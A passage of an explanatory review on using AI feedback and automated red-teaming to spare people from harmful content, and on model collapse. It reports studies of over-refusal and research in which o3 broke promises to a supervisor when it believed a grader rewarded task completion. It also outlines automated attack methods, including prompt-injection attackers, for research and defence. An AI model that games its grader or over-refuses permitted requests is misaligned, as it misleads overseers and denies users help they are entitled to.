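People also wrote the principles and worked examples in the judge's instructions. The 42,496 human-written prompts came from earlier sessions in which crowdworkers provoked a model into producing harmful responses and read them. The method avoided new exposure in training, but it relied on data from that earlier exposure.

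In the final tests, crowdworkers found the chatbot trained with AI feedback less harmful than one trained with human feedback. The comparison was somewhat lopsided, however, because the human-feedback chatbot was judged by a different standard from the one it had learned. Anthropic told the test raters to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones. The raters who had supplied the training data had no such instruction, and Bai and colleagues suspect that those raters' choices rewarded evasiveness.

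### A direct comparison

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google compared the two kinds of feedback more directly. They took Anthropic's harmlessness data, which contains human-provoked conversations and pairs of answers, and trained one preference model on the original human choices and another on labels from the language model PaLM 2 Large. They then used each preference model to train a copy of the same small chatbot. People rated the final answers as harmless or harmful.

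| Training | Answers rated harmless | After adjusting for length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised training only | 64% | 64% |
| Human feedback | 76% | 78% |
| AI feedback | 88% | 91% |

AI feedback clearly outperformed human feedback, even though it predicted human choices less accurately. On held-out pairs, the preference model trained on AI labels agreed with the human choice 69.7% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the one trained on human labels. Human choices are also an unreliable standard, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time when they labeled a sample of the original helpfulness and harmlessness data themselves.

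Lee and colleagues found no gain from combining human and AI feedback. A model trained on both beat the supervised model 71% of the time, and one trained on human feedback alone did so 74% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. They tested this only on summarizing Reddit posts, so the result doesn't show whether combining the two would help with harmful content.

AI judges can also show position bias, a tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears. When researchers swapped the order of two summaries, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the smallest PaLM 2 did so in 56%. To correct for this, they asked for every judgment twice, once in each order, and averaged the results.

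### Why refusals complicate the result

The 12-point lead for AI feedback in harmless rate could reflect better judgment, more refusals or both. The harmless rate alone isn't enough to tell which, because a chatbot that replied "I can't help with that" to everything would score 100%.

Anthropic had already run into this problem with human feedback. Some early versions of its RLHF chatbot recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. According to Bai and colleagues' RLHF paper, flatly refusing was probably enough to get a very good harmlessness score, and it is easier to learn than being helpful. The raters had also picked the worse answer at each turn, so the data contained few thoughtful replies to hostile messages. Measuring a model's judgment requires a second test made up of harmless requests that look harmful.

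### Rule-Based Rewards

OpenAI ran both tests in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). Mu and colleagues broke their policy into small statements that a judge can check one at a time, such as that an answer contains a short apology, criticizes the user, or provides any of what the user requested. A broader principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the judge to decide what counts as harmful.

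A helpful-only judge model estimates the probability φᵢ that each statement is true of an answer. The chatbot's reward is then

*R* = *R*ₕ + Σ *wᵢ* φᵢ

where *R*ₕ is the score from a preference model trained only on helpfulness, and the weights *wᵢ* set how much each statement counts. The sum also includes a few features that combine several statements into an overall grade, such as "ideal."

To find the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers to each prompt. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, these might be a perfect refusal, two clumsy ones and one that supplies the harmful content. The written rules rank the answers, and fitting minimizes

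loss = max(0, 1 + *R*(worse) − *R*(better))

for each pair. Suppose *R*ₕ is 3 for bomb instructions and 1 for a polite refusal. The loss starts at 3 and reaches zero once the weighted statements have moved the refusal up by 3 points relative to the instructions.

For training, Rule-Based Rewards needed 518 human-labeled answers, which the researchers used to tune the judge's instructions. That is about 98% fewer than the human-feedback version, for which annotators rated four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts, or roughly 27,000 answers. The annotators had access to a helpful-only model and were told to make the four answers differ in quality as much as possible. For a harmful request, the obvious way to do that was to generate a harmful answer, which they then had to read.

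The first three columns of results in the next table come from blind ratings by OpenAI's researchers. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the first two. The last column comes from Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, which checked answers to 790 unsafe prompts from real users.

| Training | Free of disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 | Safe answers to unsafe prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
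| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 85.7% |
| Human safety feedback | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 98.8% |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 95.2% |

The paper's headline result is the F1 of 97.1 against 91.7. But by that measure, the chatbot with no safety data also beats the one trained on human safety feedback. Only 70 of the 353 rated prompts called for a refusal, so a chatbot that answers everything can still look fairly safe. The last column is a better measure of safety, and human feedback did best on it. The chatbot trained with Rule-Based Rewards was somewhat less safe but refused far fewer harmless requests. A company might well accept that trade for requests involving insults but not for those involving weapons.

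The high refusal rate of the human-feedback chatbot came partly from a mistake in data collection. Its first version refused every harmless request in the test set. The researchers traced this to their instructions, which hadn't specified how often annotators should include a bad refusal among the answers to a harmless request. Only a third of those prompts had one, so the preference model barely learned that such refusals were wrong. The table shows the repaired version. The result shows that small, checkable rules are easier to get right and to fix, but it doesn't show that a model judges answers better than a careful person.

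Rule-Based Rewards also depends on a capable judge. The largest model that Mu and colleagues tried correctly judged about 94% of the statements in their human-labeled set, and the smallest about 44%.

### Wrong labels

An AI judge's accuracy varies by task. In *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), Tencent researchers used GPT-3.5 to compare answers and had people check samples of about 500 pairs per category. GPT-3.5 chose correctly 78% of the time on open questions, 56% on math and 48% on multiple-choice questions, the last no better than chance. It tended to favor detail and style over correctness.

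The chatbot picked up the same preference. After training, people preferred its answers to the original's in 58% of comparisons, counting ties as half. But the share of answers they found satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and helpful, fell from 62.9% to 58.3%. That is a loss of 11 answers on 240 test prompts, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Benchmark scores also fell, which makes a real decline more likely. So in safety training, results on head-to-head preference tests, the usual way of evaluating these methods, can improve while the answers get worse.

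When the researchers gave the judge the correct answers to math and multiple-choice questions, its accuracy on those questions rose to at least 80%, and satisfaction with the resulting chatbot rose to 65%. No such answer key exists for harassment, but the basic method had mostly harmed helpfulness. On safety prompts, satisfaction had risen from 90% to 95% with that method.

### Errors the judge and the chatbot share

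*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that RLAIF replaces a person's probability of preferring an answer with a judge model's. How much the judge's errors matter depends on which comparisons it gets wrong. In Tencent's checks, GPT-4 was about 88% accurate at recognizing harmful answers. If a judge compared answers with the same accuracy and made its mistakes at random, the preference model would still learn the right order and would score the better answer higher by ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2.

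Now suppose that all the mistakes involve one kind of answer, such as abuse phrased as polite concern. The preference model then learns to reward polite-sounding abuse, and labeling more pairs only reinforces the error. (Researchers can partly correct such biases with a small set of human labels.)

The second case is more likely when the judge and the chatbot are closely related, as they were in Constitutional AI. A chatbot that doesn't recognize veiled abuse may produce it, and a judge built from a similar model may approve it. If the same judge also scores the final test, the test won't reveal the error. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their automated tests reused the statements from training and could share those statements' errors, which is partly why they ran the human ratings. They also warn that moving feedback from people to models can magnify the models' biases.

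### Chatbots that please the grader

Even if an AI judge has no blind spots, a chatbot trained on its ratings may learn to do what the judge rewards instead of what its developers want. The developers can't tell the difference from the chatbot's behavior as long as the judge rewards what they want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the effect of a grader's preferences on a model from the effect of company leaders' preferences. They used an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described an automated grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each model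 then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the model's belief about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The researchers used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may recognize such a prompt as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

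The experiment involved coding and honesty, not ratings of harmful answers, and it didn't compare AI feedback with human feedback. RLHF might well produce the same behavior, since it also trains the chatbot against a preference model. But the result does make a judge's high scores weaker evidence of good behavior. If a chatbot behaves well because it expects the judge to approve, its score is little help in predicting what it will do when it thinks nobody is grading. Højmark and colleagues warn that more varied training examples may not solve this, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on those too.

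### What laboratories disclose in 2026

Anthropic still trains its chatbot with a constitution, though the current document is much broader than the 16 principles of 2022. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) calls it a crucial part of training that directly shapes the model's behavior. Models have also begun to help write the rules as well as apply them, since several Claude models contributed to the document along with many people, according to *Claude's Constitution* itself. It also states that Anthropic aims to keep all its other training consistent with the document.

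These descriptions don't include the number of answers that people still compare. For 2026 models, no leading laboratory appears to have published a breakdown like the one Anthropic gave in 2022, so outsiders can't tell how many harmful answers people still rate.

Laboratories report the results of the training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers both sides of the trade-off between harm and refusal. The model rarely refused harmless requests, but it gave harmless answers to single messages slightly less often than its predecessor, mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

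### The reading that remains

RLAIF mainly spares people from repeatedly comparing harmful answers. In Constitutional AI, a model made 182,831 such comparisons, about four times as many as Anthropic's raters had made for the earlier chatbot. Each time a company changes its rules, a judge model can also relabel the old pairs, which people would otherwise have to read again.

People still have to decide what the rules are, which means looking at examples of what each rule allows and what it forbids. They also supply hard cases. Both Constitutional AI and Google's comparison used hostile conversations written by people, and models could produce more prompts in the same style partly because they had these examples to imitate.

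People still have to check the AI judge's ratings. The sample they check can be small (OpenAI used 518 answers), but to be useful it has to include the ambiguous and extreme cases where the judge is most likely to fail. Reading a few hundred of those may be harder per hour than the ordinary rating work it replaces. At OpenAI, the researchers labeled the 518 answers and rated the final test themselves, so part of the exposure shifted from annotators to them.

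## Automated red-teaming in place of human attackers

Models can also attack a chatbot before its release, a job that human red-teamers have traditionally done. They already outperform people at some kinds of attack, but an automated search can report only the harms its judge model can detect.

### What the work does to people

Content moderators look at abuse that other people wrote, but red-teamers have to come up with it themselves, often by playing the abuser, and then get the chatbot to join in. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call this "interactional labor" in *When Testing AI Tests Us* and argue that taking part in abuse carries risks that watching it does not.

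For *AURA* (2024), Zhang, Amores and colleagues interviewed 22 people who work with harmful content, including seven red-teamers. One described having to "dive into white supremacist blogs" to learn how people talk there. The researchers found that the better people were at getting a model to produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves.

It is unclear how common this is. Only nine of the 67 workers surveyed in the same study were red-teamers. They spent a median of 15 hours a week on such content, while most of the full sample spent 30 to 40. Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare across the full sample, averaging 2.6 on a seven-point scale of frequency. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that little empirical research exists on the psychological effects of red-teaming.

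Pendse and colleagues therefore argue largely by analogy. American veterans who killed in war have more symptoms of PTSD than those who did not, even after researchers control for exposure to violence. A closer comparison is a virtual-reality version of Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. They showed signs of stress although they knew the learner wasn't real. They still reacted, though less strongly, when the learner communicated only by text. However, a stress response in a laboratory is not a lasting injury, and Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that red-teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks.

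Actors have routines for separating themselves from a role, and Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers adapt these routines, for instance by attacking models only from a separate user account. Not having to write the prompts may also help. One tester who ran a prepared list told Zhang and colleagues that it was reassuring to think, "okay, I didn't come up with this." Automated red-teaming could offer the same relief for nearly every prompt.

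### The automated loop

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, set out the basic method at the AI company DeepMind. With the reuse of successful attacks, it forms a loop:

1. An attacker model writes prompts.
2. The target model answers them.
3. A judge model scores how harmful each answer is.
4. The prompts that worked help the attacker write the next batch. Developers can also pair them with refusals and train the target on them.

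The researchers started by prompting the attacking model to list questions one might ask someone. It generated half a million, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. Nobody had to write insults or read half a million replies. But the model that judged the replies was trained on an existing collection of conversations in which paid people had tried to provoke chatbots, so the method still relied on earlier human exposure.

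Perez and colleagues then used the successful questions to improve the attacker. They tried giving it some as examples, fine-tuning it on them, and training it by reinforcement learning with the judge's score as the reward. Reinforcement learning worked best by far, drawing offensive replies more than 40% of the time in one version. However, that version mostly repeated one approach, and 78% of its questions contained the same word.

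### Rewarding new attacks

Training an attacker model only to succeed does not reward it for varying its attacks. If attack A works 90% of the time and attack B works 80% of the time, a model that uses A with probability *p* and B otherwise succeeds at an average rate of 0.9*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* = 1. Training therefore pushes the model to use A every time, and a developer who fixes A may never discover B.

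Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added rewards for novelty. For a prompt *x* that gets the answer *y*, the attacker's reward is

*R*(*y*) − β × (drift from ordinary text) + (bonus for randomness) + Σ λᵢ *Bᵢ*(*x*)

Here *R*(*y*) is the judge's score, and the drift penalty keeps the prompts from turning into gibberish. The novelty terms *Bᵢ* lower the reward for a prompt that resembles earlier ones in wording or meaning. They are needed because an attacker can earn the randomness bonus by choosing at random among a few attacks it has already found.

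Suppose similarity to past prompts is measured from 0 to 1, and the novelty term subtracts half of it from a prompt's score. After many uses of A, a new version of it might have a similarity of 0.9, while B has 0.2. A then scores 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45 and B scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the attacker switches to B until that becomes repetitive too. In tests on small models, this method produced more varied prompts than ordinary reinforcement learning. It drew toxic text about as well from a model completing film reviews, and better from models that follow instructions.

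*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) stores attack prompts in a grid. The rows are ten categories of harm, the columns are ten styles of attack, and each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that combination. At each step, the software picks a prompt from the grid and a different cell to fill, favoring cells whose current prompts are weak. A model rewrites the prompt to suit the new cell, and a filter discards the result if it is too close to the original. The target model then answers the new prompt. If a judge rates this answer more harmful than the one the cell's current prompt produced, the new prompt replaces the current one.

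Comparing two answers instead of scoring each one lets the search keep improving after a prompt reaches the top of a fixed scale. A better prompt can't score higher, but a judge can still pick the more harmful of the two answers.

After 2,000 steps against Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked, according to GPT-4. Removing the similarity filter raised this to 99%, but the prompts overlapped far more in their wording (0.79 instead of 0.42, where 1 means identical). A higher success rate can therefore mean that the search found fewer distinct problems.

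The researchers also trained the chatbot to refuse 1,200 of the prompts they had found. On 300 other prompts from the same kind of search, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran the search again on the retrained chatbot, 39% of the new prompts worked. The 39% figure is the better guide to how the chatbot would hold up against attackers who adapt.

People still choose the rows and columns of the grid, so the search targets only the harms they list. They also write the attacker's instructions, and the wording affects the results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave one attacker model 45 versions of real instructions and ran 22,500 attacks on five open models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm. Very general and very specific descriptions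 of the risk worked better than those in between. A developer can therefore lower the measured failure rate just by rewording the instructions.

### What people and automated search each find

Automated attackers do best in security tests. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 security challenges and found that automated approaches significantly outperformed manual ones. The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a much wider gap for GPT-Red, an OpenAI model that learns by attacking defender models while they learn to resist it. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

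GPT-Red's attacks were prompt injections, whose success is usually easy to check because the target either follows the planted instruction or doesn't. This gives the attacker a reliable signal to learn from over many attempts. It is harder to check whether an answer is abusive, because that often depends on who is speaking and to whom. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes fully automated systems as fast but poor at understanding context, and prone to sharing the blind spots of the models they test.

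In the 2022 experiments, about 36% of the questions written by paid human attackers were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the attacker model's questions at first and at most 19% after reinforcement learning. Perez and colleagues concluded that human and automated attackers find different failures. In 2024, OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* said that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work.

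Attacker models can also refuse. According to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, agents built on heavily safety-trained models decline to write attacks in sensitive categories such as self-harm. Researchers in one study got around this by using Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5 as both attacker and judge. Such refusals limit automation where it would be most useful, since replacing people in a category like self-harm would spare them a lot of harmful content.

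These problems may explain why practitioners have been slow to switch to automated red-teaming. Of 15 red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available.

### Synthetic questions about self-harm

*NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from Google, contains the most direct comparison of human and synthetic prompts on a distressing subject. A model first divided a subject such as self-harm into categories and narrower topics, which experts reviewed. A second model, fine-tuned on 2,576 expert-written entries, added a third, more specific level. Software then searched for published documents on each topic and noted which groups of people they concerned. A model used the topics, documents and groups to write questions that such people might ask a chatbot.

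The researchers gave the self-harm questions to three guard models. The table shows the share of questions that each guard passed as safe.

| Guard model | Human-written | Generic synthetic | NodeSyn, three levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 29.61% | 35.63% | 72.95% |
| B | 13.69% | 11.25% | 56.35% |
| C | 40.33% | 2.00% | 47.13% |

NodeSyn's questions got past each of the three guards most often, although their lead over human-written ones was small on guard C. The generic questions, which a model wrote from little more than a definition of self-harm, were usually much easier to catch than NodeSyn's. So the added detail mattered more than having a model write the questions.

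These results don't show that models are better than human red-teamers at getting past a guard. The source cited for the human-written questions is a study of suicidal thoughts in online forums, where people would have had no reason to hide their distress from a classifier. The comparison also counts every question that passes as a mistake by the guard. But NodeSyn writes some of its questions from the point of view of researchers and healthcare professionals, and a guard may be right to pass a nurse's question about how severe an injury is. Human reviewers checked that the questions were about self-harm, not that they were harmful.

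Rashid and colleagues also put the questions to four chatbots and had a judge model rate the answers. On average, 16.5% of the answers to NodeSyn's self-harm questions were harmful or risky, compared with 7.9% of the answers to human-written questions. This is stronger evidence because it concerns what the chatbots said. But the judge's definition of a safe answer included specific, immediate sources of help, so an answer to a researcher's question could count as risky for leaving out a crisis line.

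The guard models flagged only 0.6% to 4.2% of the same answers. Rashid and colleagues attribute the gap to mistakes by the guard models. They have some support, because people who checked 700 of the judge's ratings found errors in only 8.6%. Still, that error rate is large relative to the 16.5% failure rate, so the true failure rate could be considerably lower or higher. The developers hope the method will spare people from having to imagine traumatic scenes, which seems realistic for writing the questions.

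### Simulated trolls

Automated attackers can also test the classifiers that moderate online discussions. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) had models join real Reddit threads as invented users. Each persona combined a background and interests with a harmful strategy, such as using a sensitive subject to provoke an emotional reaction. The researchers collected 3,000 comments per model and ran them through four detectors: OpenAI's moderation tool, Google's Perspective API and two versions of Llama Guard.

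| Test comments | Average share detected |
| --- | --- |
| Six existing collections of hate and abuse | 63% to 94% |
| Simulated abuse | 31% |
| Two existing collections of trolling | 24% and 29% |
| Simulated trolling | 13.5% |

The detectors missed most of the simulated comments even though the researchers had lowered the threshold for flagging from the usual 0.5 to 0.2. Becker and colleagues, however, had found that existing detectors often recognize model-written hate speech more easily than human posts. The results probably differ because Becker's team tested hate speech, while many of the simulated comments are hostile only in the context of the thread.

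To check that the comments were harmful, five people read 100 of them in context, half written by trolling personas and half by personas told to be helpful. On average they sorted 88.8% correctly, and the majority judgment was right for 96%. Readers can therefore tell simulated trolls from polite users, but that is easier than deciding whether a borderline comment breaks a rule. Some of the comments that the detectors did not flag may be unpleasant without breaking any rule they enforce. The existing trolling collections also have this problem, yet detectors caught about twice as large a share of their comments.

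The size of the gap depended on the detector. Perspective caught 20% of the simulated trolling and at least 44% of the existing trolling. Llama Guard 2 caught 10% and at least 12%, a gap of as little as two percentage points.

The personas' harmful strategies came from a fixed list of six for trolling and four for other abuse. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss strategies that real users invent later, a limitation it shares with PersonaHate.

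### Harms the judge can't see

Suppose an attacker model sends 10,000 prompts to a chatbot and gets 1,000 harmful answers, of which 800 are open threats and 200 are coded abuse. The judge recognizes 95% of the threats but none of the coded abuse. The developers train the chatbot on the failures the judge reports, which removes 95% of the threats and leaves the coded abuse unchanged. They then repeat the test.

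| | Harmful answers, first test | Reported | Harmful answers, second test | Reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open threats | 800 | 760 | 40 | 38 |
| Coded abuse | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 760 | 240 | 38 |

The developers see failures fall by 95%, but harmful answers have fallen by only 76%, and most of those left are coded abuse. The problem gets worse if the attacker is also trained on the judge's scores. It gets no reward for eliciting coded abuse, so it stops doing so, and eventually even the full transcripts contain none.

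The judge can also mistake harmless answers for harmful ones. If it does so 2% of the time, an attacker that tries 100 variations of a prompt has an 87% chance of at least one false success, assuming the errors are independent. When Samvelyan and colleagues tested their method on cybersecurity, the automated judge counted every attack as successful, while human experts put the rate between 80% and 94%. False alarms take up reviewers' time, but reviewers can at least check them.

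The obvious remedy is a better judge, and judges can be very accurate on clear cases. In *ARES* (2026), three security researchers checked 100 randomly chosen results. They agreed with the judge on all the answers it had marked as refusals and on 96% of those it had marked unsafe. A second judge model agreed with the first at least 97% of the time, but two models can agree because they make the same mistakes.

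Judges are also easy to sway. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Perez and colleagues suggested lowering the judge's threshold to catch more failures. That works only if the judge scores coded abuse somewhat higher than harmless text, and it gives people more false alarms to read.

People can also write the first prompts. *Bridging the Scale Gap* (2026), which tests image generators, uses human-written attacks as seeds for a model to expand. Many of these seeds look harmless but lead to unsafe or biased images, a kind of failure that depends on cultural knowledge. Seeds can put coded abuse back into the search, but the judge won't learn to recognize it unless people also label some of the answers.

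Finally, people can read a sample of the results. The sample needs to include answers that the judge passed, because those contain the abuse it missed. In the first test above, the judge passed 9,240 answers, 200 of them coded abuse. A reviewer who reads 100 of the passed answers at random would find about two cases on average, and would find none about 11% of the time. If only 20 were coded abuse, the chance of finding none would rise to about 80%, so a sample of this size would probably miss a rarer failure.

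Red-teaming sometimes still needs people. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes a public event where judges worked all weekend to evaluate every report by hand, because what counts as a harm is often subjective. Anthropic, too, kept paying people to attack its Constitutional Classifiers after automated attacks had largely failed.

As automated search takes over the attacks it handles well, human red-teamers may be left with material that the models' training data barely covers. Pendse and colleagues warn that this material could be more consistently disturbing than what red-teamers see now, and worse for their health. Working fewer hours might offset the harm, but nobody has compared a short week of extreme material with a longer week of milder material.

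## What happens when models train on the output of models

Generated threats, AI preference labels and automated attacks become training data for another model, which may in turn write or label the data for its successor. Over many rounds, the data can lose variety and accuracy, a problem known as model collapse. Unwanted traits can also spread from one model to another through data that appears free of them.

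### How rare material disappears

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes early collapse, when a model loses the rare parts of the original data, from late collapse, when its output hardly resembles that data and usually varies much less. The main cause is that every training set is finite, so it always leaves something out by chance.

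The simplest example is a normal distribution, the bell curve. Draw *n* numbers from it, fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood (choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable), draw *n* numbers from the new curve, and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Since that mean lies closer to the sampled numbers than the true mean does, the fitted variance comes out slightly too small on average:

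expected variance after *k* rounds = (1 − 1/*n*)ᵏ × original variance

With *n* = 100, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average, so an average of about 37% is left after 100 rounds. A few runs in which the variance grew pull that average up, and in half of all runs less than about 13% would be left.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the bias, and the expected variance then stays constant. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1, because gains and losses multiply. A variance that grows by 50% in one round and falls by 50% in the next ends up at 75% of its starting value. In a typical run of 100 rounds with *n* = 100, about 36% of the variance would remain with the correction, compared with 13% without it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also finds that biased estimation speeds up collapse.

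Categories of harmful content can disappear. Suppose a form of abuse makes up 0.1% of the data, each training set has 1,000 examples, and each model reproduces the proportions it was trained on. The chance that a training set contains no example of this abuse is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The next model would then never produce any, and the category couldn't return by itself. If the set contains only one or two examples, the category could still disappear in the next round. The chance that it has disappeared is about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. A category that makes up 10% of the data is almost certain to remain after ten rounds.

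Rare categories are often the ones a safety classifier most needs. OpenAI found that 0.017% of user prompts contained hateful threats. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 prompts would include none about 84% of the time. People who want to get around a classifier also look for the kinds of abuse it misses.

A developer may not notice the loss, because failing on 0.1% of messages lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) found a similar problem in language models trained repeatedly on synthetic text. Demographic disparities grew even as perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, improved.

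Developers can keep rare categories in synthetic data by listing them. In pipelines based on a constitution, for example, a generator that has to write 1,000 examples of every listed category produces the rare ones however seldom they occur in real traffic. Variations that aren't on the list can still be lost.

Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it continue passages from those articles, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated the process. Later models were worse at predicting real articles. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colors. Discouraging repetition made the results worse, but mixing a random 10% of the original articles into each round of training kept the damage small.

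### Keeping the original data

Both calculations assume that developers throw out the old data every round, which they seldom have any reason to do. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, worked out what happens when they keep it. They used linear regression, in which the answer is a weighted sum of *d* inputs plus random noise with variance σ². The first model learns from *T* real examples, and each model then labels *T* more examples for its successors. The average error of the *n*th model on real data is

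replacing old data: *n* × σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1)

accumulating data: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) × σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The data added in round *i* makes up 1/*i* of the training set, so its noise shifts the model 1/*i* as much and adds 1/*i*² as much to the squared error.

The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's. In the middle column, developers discard the old data but generate a larger synthetic set each round, to match the size of the accumulated dataset.

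| Models trained so far | Replacing, same size | Replacing, growing size | Accumulating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

A larger synthetic set therefore slows the growth of the error but does not stop it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. Replacing the data raised the error at every model size, while accumulating it kept the error steady or lowered it.

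The proof assumes that the true relationship has the same form as the model and that the noise is equally large every round. It also assumes that every round reuses the original inputs and generates new answers only, which matters more for safety data. A model that writes threats generates the inputs too, so the formula can't show whether a rare kind of threat would disappear.

An experiment with pictures of faces is more informative because the models generated everything. Accumulating data greatly slowed the decline, but the error still rose slowly. The generated faces continued to vary in major features such as gender, while glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. A rare form of abuse is more like the glasses than like gender, so it could disappear from generated data in the same way.

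Keeping the original data guarantees that a rare category never vanishes from the training set, but its share can still become too small to matter. If a generator refuses to write a category that makes up 0.1% of the real data, adding nine synthetic sets of equal size reduces its share to 0.01%.

Later theory is less reassuring about accumulation in general. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data avoids collapse when the models are sufficiently well behaved, but that some models still collapse severely. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero.

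The results in *Strong Model Collapse* appear to contradict those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues because the two papers define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term for error that grows without limit. *Strong Model Collapse* uses it when a mixture of real and synthetic data does worse than real data alone, and compares training sets of the same size, so each synthetic example replaces a real one. An error that levels off at 1.64 times its original value counts as collapse only under the second definition. For a developer who already has real data, the results support adding synthetic examples to it, but not replacing real examples with synthetic ones.

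### Filtering with an outside verifier

The basic theory of collapse leaves out the filtering that developers usually do before training on synthetic data. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a verifier, a person or a stronger model that accepts or rejects each generated example. They proved, again for linear regression, that filtering can prevent collapse and even improve on the original model. However, if the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the model ends up matching the verifier, including its errors.

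Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the verifier's best guess is 11, and the first model's estimate is 8. Suppose also that each round halves the distance between the model's estimate and the verifier's guess.

| Round | Model's estimate | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 10.63 | 0.63 |
| Many | 11 | 1 |

The model improves for two rounds and then gets worse as it takes on the verifier's bias. It still finishes better than it started, because the verifier was closer to the truth than the first model. If the verifier's guess were 13, the model would finish worse than it started.

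Yi and colleagues saw the early gains in practice. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output, keeping only the 10% that a verifier rated most realistic. The generator reached 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, not far from the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without filtering, the images deteriorated badly. But the verifier had learned from the same 60,000 real images, and with verifiers trained on fewer images, progress stopped early or reversed. Filtering therefore still requires real data to train the verifier.

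The filter also reduced variety somewhat. Yi and colleagues had to pick the best 10% of images for each digit separately, because otherwise most of the selected images would have been of digits that were easy to generate. Even then, the verifier disproportionately rejected kinds of image that were harder to generate. A filter for synthetic abuse could likewise reject a disproportionate share of unusual insults.

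In a test on news summaries, filtering improved a small language model for several rounds before the gains leveled off. This filter had an unusual advantage because it scored each summary against one that a person had written. Without filtering, the model neither improved nor collapsed over 15 rounds, so a short loop of training on model output isn't always destructive.

Developers can combine filtering with the other precautions. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a process in which a strong labeler checks each new batch, and each new model starts from the same base model and trains on all the data checked so far. Restarting from the base model prevents errors from passing directly from one model's weights to the next, although they can still pass through the data.

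### Safety classifiers over several generations

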